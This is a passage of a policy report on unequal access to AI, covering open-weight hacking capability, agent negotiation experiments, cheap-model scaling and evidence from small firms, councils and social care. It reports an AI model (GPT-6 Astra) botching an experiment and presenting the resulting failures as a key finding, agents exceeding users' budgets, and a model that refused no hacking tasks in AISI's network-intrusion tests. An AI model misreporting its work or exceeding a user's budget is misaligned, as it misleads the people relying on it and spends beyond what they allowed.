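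The December tests nearly tested the upper limit directly. AISI gave Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 the same simulated company networks to break into. Martin reports that on the smaller network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither broke into the most difficult network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. The results show that an ability Anthropic had restricted in June was available for anyone to download in November. They don't show that either model could get into a well-protected company, because the networks had no human defenders, and ten attempts are too few to say which model is better.

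They also show that Moonshot's precautions achieved little. Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, even without modification. Removing cyberattack material from training may have weakened the model, but it did not keep it below the level that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

A limit fixed at one level of ability doesn't last long. Suppose a government had decided in April 2026 that the public must never have a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger, and Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches Mythos 5, so the ban would have held for about seven months. After that, it would mainly have restricted people who use American companies' services, such as a council's IT officer, while a capable criminal could use Kimi. The limit would still offer some protection against people with little skill or money, because Kimi has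 around three trillion parameters and a criminal would need to rent powerful computers to run it.

Governments could try to preserve a fixed limit by stopping companies from publishing weights above it. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would not bind Moonshot, and it would take away the models that newsrooms can run privately. An agreement that included China could work better, but it would need a common threshold and a way to check compliance, and even the American thresholds are partly secret.

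The limit could instead move as open-weight models improve. Developers would withhold only abilities well beyond those of the best open-weight model, and loosen the safeguards on older abilities as those became available anyway. Defenders would get the restricted abilities first, giving them a few months to repair software before everyone else caught up. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as advance notice of when abilities will reach the public without a closed developer's protections. A few months can be enough to fix the most important flaws that hackers could exploit, if the people who run small networks install the repairs. A town with one IT officer may not install them in time, so it would need help with its defences as well as access to a model.

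A delay of a few months helps much less in biology, because nobody can repair human bodies as quickly as software, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than the present lag. The case for a fixed limit is strongest there, but the limit would have to cover open-weight developers to have much effect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. That forecast came from an assessment of cyber risk, but a model that good at hacking will probably be good at biology too, unless its developer removes more from its training than Moonshot did.

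## Whether a weaker system is enough against a stronger one

Most small institutions will do much of their work with a system weaker than the best public model, usually to save money. How much this puts them at a disadvantage depends on the kind of work, and sometimes on who their opponent is.

A task has an absolute standard if the quality of the result doesn't depend on what anyone else does, as with summarising a planning file. In a contest, such as a lawsuit, a wage negotiation or an election, the result also depends on the opponent. Some tasks combine the two. If a state has money for ten flood-defence grants, a town's application has to be complete, but it also has to be among the ten best. When every town gets a better model, a town needs a better application to win a grant.

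### Work with an absolute standard

Cheaper models can do some professional tasks about as well as expensive ones. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take a professional several hours. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on them and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.8%, while the more expensive Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%. The margins of error are about five points, so Sonnet's lead may not be real, but Fable showed no clear advantage over either cheaper model.

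Kan, Megalaa and their co-authors at the industry analysts SemiAnalysis think many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Their benchmark, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), covers the fields where the best models matter most, so it includes law and finance but deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That roughly fits the needs of a town council, which could answer residents' letters with a cheap model but might want a better one when a developer appeals a decision.

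In a stricter test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, according to Mantell and Stewart, and graded the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch's researchers could spot this mistake, but a town clerk might not spot a similar one in a traffic study.

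In the November round described in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of general ability. Neither met the employee standard. The index may not have reflected the gap partly because it averages abilities that differ from model to model. Lee shows this for the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

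This is a problem for any law that defines the access floor by a benchmark score. A supplier could comply with a model that does a council's work much worse than a rival with the same score. Testing models on a sample of real council jobs would be safer. Epoch's tasks are few and come from a single research group, so the gap in a planning office could be larger or smaller than 17 points. When even the best model makes serious mistakes, somebody has to check the work whichever model the council buys. The money the council saves on a cheaper model might pay for some of that checking.

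### Availability, quality and quantity

An institution can be at a disadvantage in a contest in several ways at once. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) distinguishes three. Availability is whether somebody has a working agent at all, which takes more than a chatbot account because someone with some skill has to connect the model to files and software. Quality covers an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. For example, an aggressive agent may do well in a price negotiation and badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents somebody can run.

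Sharp and colleagues think these disparities differ from earlier digital divides because an agent acts in a person's place, sometimes directly against somebody else's agent. They also argue that the disparities compound. Suppose one old zoning decision would defeat the developer's appeal, and that a weak agent finds it in 10% of searches and a strong one in 30%:

| | One search | Ten searches |
|---|---|---|
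| Weak agent | 10% | 65% |
| Strong agent | 30% | 97% |

Here the weak agent with ten searches does better than the strong agent with one, so a large allowance of a mediocre model could be more useful than a small allowance of an excellent one. The figures hold only if the searches are independent. Real agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra searches would probably help less than this.

Results also depend on the user's skill, so two people with identical agents can get very different results. Sharp and colleagues expect falling costs to make "good enough" agents widely available, but they also expect companies to reserve better planning and more tools for premium customers. Large numbers of agents may remain too expensive for small organisations. Sharp and colleagues suggest the idea of "universal basic agency", a baseline of AI assistance for every citizen, but leave open how good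 it would need to be to be worth having.

They also ask whether such inequality is unfair at all, since societies already let rich litigants hire better lawyers. One reason to treat AI agents more strictly is that they scale. A good lawyer has limited hours and will let some small claims go, but a landlord with enough tokens could use agents to fight every tenant over every deposit.

### What happens when unequal agents bargain

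Sharp and colleagues write that studies show a sophisticated corporate agent can consistently exploit a weaker consumer agent. They cite a magazine article and *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), whose experiment supports a somewhat narrower claim.

In the experiment, nine models negotiated the prices of cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent had the retail price and its own budget, and the seller's agent had the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale price. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, for 50 products at five budgets each. Stronger models generally got better deals, and within Alibaba's Qwen family the larger models did better in both roles.

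But the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was buying, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points between sellers, compared with only 2.6 points between buyers when it was selling. A shopper with a weak agent could therefore lose a lot to a strong seller, but these figures don't show that a better agent would have prevented the loss. OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest overall but closed fewer deals than average, which reduced its total profit as a seller. Some agents made worse mistakes than accepting a poor price, such as spending more than the user's budget.

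Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

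People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or 13% and 12% of the mean price of about $20. In the most striking case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, which would exaggerate the estimates. The company sells both models and could benefit from publicity about what the stronger one earns its users, but it also published its weak results, including a statistically insignificant difference in the chance of selling an item.

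The people who got worse deals mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic also showed them what they had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results, without revealing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that some people noticed a difference. In a real market, a council would see only one result, and if it didn't know it had overpaid, it would have no reason to change its supplier or ask for a better model.

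*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that the stronger model always wins. The study ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over how much to deliver and what to pay. Better models did create more value. Before counting the cost of delay, the strongest tier captured 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest 91.0%. Models in the weakest tier agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier.

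Moving from the weakest tier to the middle one removed nearly all the disastrous contracts, and moving to the top tier removed very few more. This is good evidence in favour of an access floor for small businesses.

The division of the gains followed a different pattern. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better, as in Project Deal. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But between companies, a model's maker was a more reliable predictor of its share than its ability was. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' flagships, while Google's kept 48%. A small firm that bought the strongest model it could afford might still end up with one that was poor at selling.

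Liang and Xu told each agent how much it would lose from delay, and both sides knew the figures. This setting had the largest influence on the division, explaining 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The two results are compatible, because a stated loss from delay changes what an agent should accept, whereas "lowball at first" is mostly a matter of style. A firm that can't afford a better model might therefore gain something by configuring its existing model more carefully.

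None of these experiments closely resembles a lawsuit or a pay round. In a pay round, people negotiate for weeks, and AI mostly helps them prepare. The experiments also varied the model but never gave one side more agents than the other, so they provide no evidence about the effect of having more agents.

### How much it helps to close part of the gap

Economists often describe a contest between two sides with a simple formula:

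win chance = s^a / (s^a + r^a)

Here s is the strength of one side, r is the strength of its rival, and a is how decisive strength is. If a is zero, the contest is a coin toss. If a is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. Only the ratio of the two strengths matters:

| Strength of the smaller side | Chance of winning if a = 1 | Chance of winning if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of its rival's | 9% | 0.1% |
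| Half its rival's | 33% | 11% |
| Four fifths of its rival's | 44% | 34% |
| Equal to its rival's | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an access floor raises a newspaper from a tenth of its opponent's strength to half. Supporters of the floor can point out that the paper's chance of winning rises from 9% to 33%, and about a hundredfold in the more decisive contest (a = 3). Those who want watchdogs to have the strongest systems can reply that the paper still loses the more decisive contest eight times out of nine.

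The two sides disagree about the value of a. At a = 1, raising the weaker system from a tenth to half of the stronger system's strength adds 24 percentage points, and going from half to equality adds only 17. At a = 3, the first improvement adds 11 points and the second adds 39. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a floor when a = 1 and from full equality when a = 3. The coup argument implies a high a, because an auditor who comes close to finding a hidden loyalty in a government's AI has still failed to find it.

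Nobody seems to have measured *a* for the contests that small institutions face. It is probably low in a lawsuit where the facts clearly favour one side, and in an election where most voters made up their minds long ago. It could be high in a tender, where a bid that scores one point less than the winner gets nothing. Strength also depends on much more than AI. A union's strength in pay talks comes mainly from its members' willingness to strike, so a model twice as good might barely change *s*. The table therefore probably exaggerates what either proposal would achieve.

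The formula also applies when a universal programme helps both sides. Suppose a tenant has a strength of 1 and a landlord has 10. If a subsidy doubles both, the ratio doesn't change, so the tenant's chance at a = 1 stays at 9%. If an allowance adds 4 to each instead, the tenant has 5 against the landlord's 14, and the chance rises to 26%. The landlord could respond by spending more, but would have to reach a strength of 50 to push the tenant back to 9%. A fixed allowance can therefore help the weaker side even when the stronger side gets the same amount, while a percentage discount may not.

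### Whether cheap models catch up by themselves

These differences would shrink without any programme if cheap models caught up with the best ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that they will. A meek model is one trained or run on a small budget.

Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Earlier research found that loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, C:

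loss = 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155

No amount of computing removes the 1.7, and each increase in computing removes less of the rest. Every year, hardware provides 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make that computing 2.8 times as effective. Both improvements help everyone, but the leading developers also multiply their spending by about 3.6 a year, while the meek model's budget stays at $1,000.

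If the leader and the meek model both start by spending $1,000, then under the formula the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader is spending around $340 million, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. By then the meek model predicts text so well that the leader has little left to gain.

People who only want to use a model should see the gap close faster, because a fixed price pays for a model about nine times larger each year. Gundlach and colleagues checked this against models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and found that the best of them had come very close to the best overall on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may have been growing.

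Prices since then have mostly fit the prediction. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, so waiting a few months can save a council a lot of money.

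In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the price of a given quality of AI roughly halved each year. That is much slower than Roodman and Bye's figure, probably in part because they looked for the cheapest model that reached each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through a problem at length before answering and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

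Performance on long tasks also shows little sign of converging so far. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. Small differences in reliability can produce gaps this large. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job without error 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will do so 12% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues make the same calculation for benchmarks and conclude that leading models keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

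The prediction's main assumptions are that spending and efficiency keep growing at similar rates, that loss tracks what people find useful, and that everyone trains on the same fixed body of human text. The third has become the least accurate. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models and by rewarding them for solving problems with checkable answers, so a leading model can learn things that are not in the shared text. Gundlach and colleagues foresaw this and said they were unsure whether their scaling model would apply in that case.

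They make a second exception for adversarial settings, where a small difference in ability can decide who wins, as in a running race. Their formula shows why this could matter. After ten years the gap in loss is less than half its peak, but the meek model's avoidable loss, the part above 1.7, is about seven times the leader's, up from about twice at the peak. The ratio keeps growing even as the gap shrinks, and the contest formula depends only on the ratio. If strength in court depended on how rarely a model made avoidable mistakes, a tenant with a cheap model could get better advice every year and still fall further behind the landlord.

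## What AI access has done for small businesses

A cheap AI model helps a small firm only if the owner runs the business better because of it. The most reliable way to test this is to choose randomly which firms get AI, so that there is no other systematic difference between those that get it and those that don't. Few researchers have done this with small firms. Comparing firms that chose AI with firms that didn't is less reliable, because well-run businesses tend to adopt new tools first. Asking managers whether AI has helped them is less reliable still.

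### The Kenyan trial

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which ran from May to November 2023 with a model that is now several generations old. The trial used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 small business owners across Kenya. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. About two thirds worked in food, clothing or farming. Monthly profits ranged from roughly $15 near the bottom of the group to $340 near the top.

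In a trial in Kenya, 322 of 640 small-business owners were randomly chosen to get free, unlimited use of an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions about small Kenyan firms, so it would suggest raising money from relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than from venture capitalists. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. One coffee vendor asked how to refuse customers credit politely. The other 318 owners got a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

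Otis and colleagues then surveyed both groups four times over about two months and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. They measured effects in standard deviations, which express a change relative to how widely results vary between firms:

| Owners with the adviser | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Rough change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
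| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | none detectable |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |

AI access may still have produced an average gain as small as that from ordinary business training. The loss among weaker performers is better established than the gain among stronger ones. It remains statistically significant after Otis and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran, while the interval for stronger performers includes zero. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that stronger performers "may have benefited".

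Stronger and weaker performers asked about similar subjects, sent similar numbers of messages and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they followed different suggestions. Among weaker performers without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and having the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. Stronger performers described more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe that started renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

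A discount can easily reduce a shop's profit. If a shop buys something for 70 shillings and sells it for 100, cutting the price by 10% reduces its margin from 30 shillings to 20, so it has to sell 50% more to earn the same profit. A current model can calculate this and warn the owner, which might have prevented some of the losses in Kenya. But the calculation requires the shop's figures, which an owner who keeps no accounts can't supply.

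The evidence that stronger and weaker performers had different results is firmer than the evidence for why. Otis and colleagues planned that comparison in advance but looked for the cause afterwards. In their first draft, they thought weaker performers had asked for help with harder tasks, but they later dropped that explanation. Poor judgement may also explain only part of the difference. Low revenue can come from a bad location or a lack of cash as well as from bad decisions, and a shop that clears $15 a month can't absorb the cost of a failed advertisement.

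Owners' previous experience with chatbots made no detectable difference. The trial's appendix reports that 36% of owners used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial, but the article for managers reports that 80% had never used a generative AI tool. If the appendix is right, more than a third of the owners without the adviser could ask ChatGPT instead, so the trial partly measured what the adviser added for owners who already had a chatbot.

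### Trials since then

Rembrand Koning, a member of the Kenyan team, later joined Hyunjin Kim and Dahyeon Kim in a trial that gave every firm AI but taught only half of them where to use it. The trial, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), covered 515 fast-growing start-ups in a programme run by the business school INSEAD. Each firm received about $25,000 in credits and tools from suppliers including OpenAI and Google, plus three hours of technical training a week, according to Buteau in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. For another hour each week, 255 firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, including one that automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments. The other 260 spent that hour on general lessons about starting a business.

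The firms that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 11 percentage points more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for labour did not change.

A typical firm probably gained much less revenue than the ratio suggests, because only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue when they joined and the gains were largest in the top tenth. One firm went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. The trial lasted ten weeks and relied partly on self-reports, and the firms that had just spent weeks looking for uses of AI may have been more likely to report them. New companies can also redesign their work much faster than an established business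 such as a taqueria, which has a lease and a lunch rush to handle.

Unlike in Kenya, start-ups that were already doing well at the beginning did not gain more than the rest, according to the commentary *The Mapping Problem*.

The small firms in a Czech trial called AI Klub were more typical. The trial's registration, *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025), describes 168 firms, of which 112 were randomly chosen to be invited to workshops on tools such as ChatGPT and 56 were offered no programme. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) credits the workshops with a 26% rise in AI adoption and says sales and profits grew more than at similar firms that "did not complete the program". These results are encouraging, but owners who finish a course may be better organised than those who drop out, and in groups of 56, a few firms with unusually good years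 could move the average. World Bank staff also helped run the trial.

Small firms can gain from AI without learning to use it if somebody else builds it into a service they already use. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan et al., 2025) reports seven experiments from 2023 and 2024 on a large online marketplace where most sellers are small businesses. The platform added AI to one part of its service at a time, for a random set of customers or products. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Using AI to improve search and product descriptions raised sales by roughly 2% to 3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect.

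The chatbot probably did so well because customers in the comparison group had no live help before buying. Many small shops also offer no live help in the evening. The estimates often suggest larger gains for smaller and newer sellers, but they are too imprecise to rely on. The platform also had a stake in the outcome, and it employed one of the researchers while two others consulted for it.

### Company data and surveys

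The best evidence from company records covers Europe. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4% on average, with no loss of jobs in the short run. To avoid comparing good firms with bad ones, they matched each European firm to similar American firms and used the Americans' rate of AI adoption in place of the European firm's own choice. This method fails if something else raises both AI use and productivity in similar firms on both sides of the Atlantic, as a boom in one industry could.

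Medium and large firms gained the most. The gains also depended on spending on software, data and training, which larger firms can more easily afford. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that each extra percentage point of spending on training increased AI's effect by 5.9%. The 4% average may therefore be too high for a firm with five employees, particularly one that has bought only a subscription.

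Surveys of managers are less encouraging. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and found that more than 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on productivity over the previous three years. Even if these managers are right, both figures mostly describe past use, which was often light.

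Neither survey is a good guide to AI's effect on a taqueria or a plumber. In a large company, a thousand employees can each save an hour a week without the company selling more or spending less, so the saved time doesn't show up in its accounts. A plumber who saves five hours on invoices can take another job that week, but may go home earlier instead, a benefit that profit figures don't measure. Small firms' earnings also fluctuate. If a shop's takings vary by 15% from month to month, its owner is unlikely to notice a 4% gain or to know that AI caused it.

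### Skill or price

Like the British firms surveyed by the ONS, firms in the World Bank's data mostly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs for not adopting AI. Enterprise Europe Network's *AI's entry into practice is hampered by the "operability trap"*, a report on a 2026 survey of 201 Czech firms, quotes the head of a digital agency who blames "lack of imagination" and says that only a demonstration on the firm's own processes can overcome it. Digital agencies presumably sell such demonstrations, but the start-up trial supports the agency head's explanation.

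The Kenyan trial is good evidence that a low price is not enough to ensure that small businesses benefit from AI. The adviser was free to owners and cost the researchers only a few dollars for each, compared with hundreds of dollars for most business training, yet the average owner saw no clear gain. Regular ChatGPT users did no better than the rest, which suggests that the missing skill wasn't knowing how to use a chatbot. It was probably the ability to tell which advice suited the business, which a course in writing prompts wouldn't teach.

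*Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes workshops at an American small business centre where owners used an AI tool to draft business plans. The owners helped each other tell accurate text from text that only sounded plausible, and rewrite generic passages for their own customers. The evidence comes from ten interviews and includes no measure of profit, but this kind of help is inexpensive and directly addresses what seems to have gone wrong in Kenya.

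Owners also need time and staff to act on good advice. In a study reported by MIT Sloan, software developers' coding activity rose by up to 180% with AI tools, while the number of products they released rose by 30%. Somebody still had to test, approve and launch what they wrote, and in a small firm that is often the owner, who is already busy. An AI tool that writes twenty advertisements in a minute doesn't help much if the owner has time to check only two.

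The Harvard institute goes further and says the start-up trial shows that the real obstacle is finding where AI creates value, not cost or skill. The trial can't rule out cost, because every firm received the same generous credits. At the prices used earlier, $25,000 would pay for 500 of the council's $50 searches through its zoning decisions. Start-ups with a tenth of that budget might have found just as many uses but been unable to afford them. Teaching firms to find more uses will also tend to increase the tokens they need, so price could become the main barrier once skill no longer is.

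A British trial now under way tests whether price or skill is the main obstacle for small businesses using AI. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) describes a plan to give 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms a half-day workshop in December 2025 and then randomly assign them to three groups. About 200 firms get nothing more, about 50 get a year of free access to a paid AI tool, and another 50 get the tool plus nine months of consulting. The free tool should make a difference by itself if price is the main obstacle, but most of the improvement should come with the consulting if the obstacle is skill.

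With groups this small, a finding of "no difference" would not rule out a useful benefit. A trial with 50 firms in one group and 200 in the other can reliably detect only revenue differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the estimated gain among stronger performers in Kenya. Two other studies should add evidence from poorer and less formal businesses. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) is testing a short online course in Chile, and a World Bank team registered *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026) in May.

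Until those results arrive, the claim that skill is a bigger barrier than cost looks right for chatbots, which are cheap or free. It is untested for agents that run all day, which could easily cost a small firm more than it earns from using them.

### Who keeps the gains

The Kenyan and start-up trials gave some firms an advantage that most of their competitors didn't have. The owners in Kenya were spread across the country, so few can have been competing with each other. A universal programme would help every firm in a street at once, so its results could be quite different.

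Suppose AI saves Maria, the taqueria owner, $400 a month on ordering and bookkeeping. If no other taqueria has AI, she keeps the money. If they all save the same amount, some will lower their prices to compete, Maria will have to follow, and most of the $400 will go to customers. If only a large chain has AI, she has to match the chain's prices without the savings. Universal access might therefore barely raise her profit but still keep her in business.

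The same reasoning applies to the Kenyan losses. Owners who cut their prices earned less, but their customers presumably paid less too. The trial measured only the effect on owners, so their 8% loss overstates the cost to Kenya as a whole.

The marketplace experiments come closer to a test of universal access. In most of them, the platform randomly chose which customers got the AI service, and those customers could use it across many competing sellers. Customers with the service spent more in total, which suggests that sellers were not merely taking sales from each other, although some of the money may have come from other websites. Fang and colleagues warn that competition could still eliminate the gains if more of the industry adopts AI.

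Larger rivals can also spread the cost of a big job over many sales. If an agent needs $6,000 worth of tokens to build and test a system that predicts how much food to order, a chain with 300 restaurants pays $20 per restaurant, while Maria pays the full $6,000. A monthly allowance that covers letters and bookkeeping wouldn't change that, but a trade association could lower her cost by paying for the system once and sharing it among its members. The company that makes her till software could do the same for its customers.

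The supplier could then take part of the gain. If the marketplace's chatbot raises a seller's sales by 16%, the marketplace can raise its commission, and a seller who depends on it for most orders will probably pay.

CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, found that American firms that employ people with AI skills tend to have higher sales, but that the link weakens among very large firms and those that already have many such employees. This suggests that the largest companies gain less from each extra specialist, which leaves smaller firms some chance to narrow the gap if they can find and afford the staff. The finding is a correlation, however, so it doesn't show that hiring an AI specialist would raise a small firm's sales.

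## What AI access has done for local government, newsrooms and unions

Hardly anyone has measured whether AI has made planning decisions fairer, helped reporters uncover more or helped union members get better contracts. Profit is a rough guide to whether AI has helped a shop, but councils and unions have no equivalent, and a newspaper can make more money while doing worse journalism. Most studies count the hours that staff save, which is less useful to know. Most are also about government, so the evidence is fairly plentiful for councils, patchy for newsrooms and very thin for unions.

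### Councils: many claims, few measurements

*AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) is based on a review of 101 case studies of AI in UK councils and interviews with 35 people from councils, central government and other organisations, carried out between October 2025 and February 2026. Councils mostly use AI for note-taking, transcription and translation. Sixty case studies claimed more efficient services, 42 claimed better services and 12 claimed cash savings. Only 44 quantified any benefit, and Fenning did not independently verify the claims.

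Greater Cambridge's planning service used a model to summarise comments from a public consultation, and says this cut the job from 18.5 hours of officers' time to 16 minutes. Even if a planner checked the summaries by reading a tenth of the comments in full at the old speed, the job would take only about two hours.

Birmingham's redaction tool removes personal details from a document in 90 seconds instead of ten minutes, with a success rate of 95%. The 5% failure rate matters more than the time saved, because one missed name could expose someone who complained about a neighbour. The council's claimed saving of 85% is the difference between the two times, so it seems to include little time for anyone to check the result.

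Councils tend to write case studies about projects that worked. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got a more sober picture from its 2025 survey, which Fenning reports:

| Benefit of AI | Councils that had achieved it | Negligible so far | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient services | 36% | 23% | 40% |
| More productive staff | 33% | 27% | 39% |
| Cost savings | 21% | 28% | 51% |
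| Benefits for service users | 18% | 25% | 57% |

In every row, more councils didn't know than gave any other answer, and the number that didn't know was highest in the row for the people the services are meant to help.

Saving time rarely saves a council money unless it can stop paying someone outside the council. Swindon used to pay more than £600 to have a short document turned into an easy-read version for people with learning disabilities, and now does it for 7 to 10 pence. Fenning's interviewees said that hours saved by council staff went into doing the job properly, because many employees had already been working unpaid overtime or skipping procedures they had no time to follow. That improves public services, but the improvement doesn't appear in a budget. Fenning found no evidence that AI had affected the number of council jobs, although one council planned to cut a vacant report-writing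 post that it had been filling with agency staff.

Only one case study, from Westminster, included a claim of new income. Officers there noticed that advertisers were not paying business rates on digital bus shelters, and found about 260 unlisted shelters to investigate. They considered building an AI tool for this, but decided to check each site by hand with Google Street View instead.

### Social workers' notes

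Social care is the council service that AI seems most likely to have improved as well as sped up. Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they help, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). Much of the rest goes on records. A tool that transcribes a home visit and drafts the case note lets them look at the person instead of a laptop.

The best-known tool is Magic Notes, a commercial product that 85 UK councils were using by 2025. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a small pilot with 20 staff, in which social workers estimated that they saved around 11 hours a week, nearly a third of a normal working week. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, ran a larger evaluation with 91 staff in three councils in 2024. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult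 social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that practitioners found their direct work with people had improved, but that correcting inaccuracies and assumptions in the summaries was sometimes slow.

Errors in these notes can be serious. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker is an associate director, spoke to social workers in 17 councils. Some had caught notes falsely reporting that a client was having suicidal thoughts. Some spent a few minutes checking each transcript and others spent hours. A social worker who saves an hour of writing gains time if checking takes ten minutes but loses time if it takes two hours. Parker notes that a careful worker with an AI draft may still produce better notes than an overstretched one without it.

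Other errors are nearly impossible to catch one note at a time. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (London School of Economics, 2025) reports that Gemma, a Google model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. Each summary might look accurate on its own, so somebody would have to compare many of them to see the pattern, and few councils are set up to do that. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's verdict that councils' approaches to ethics and evaluation are "limited and light-touch". When Nesta, a British innovation charity, organised a public deliberation about Magic Notes, people who used social care asked to help test the summaries. They would be well placed to notice if a note made their condition sound milder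 than it was.

One of Fenning's examples goes beyond saving time. A council used AI to combine scattered records into a single chronology, so that young people in care could understand their own childhoods and perhaps find people they had lost touch with. The old systems did this badly.

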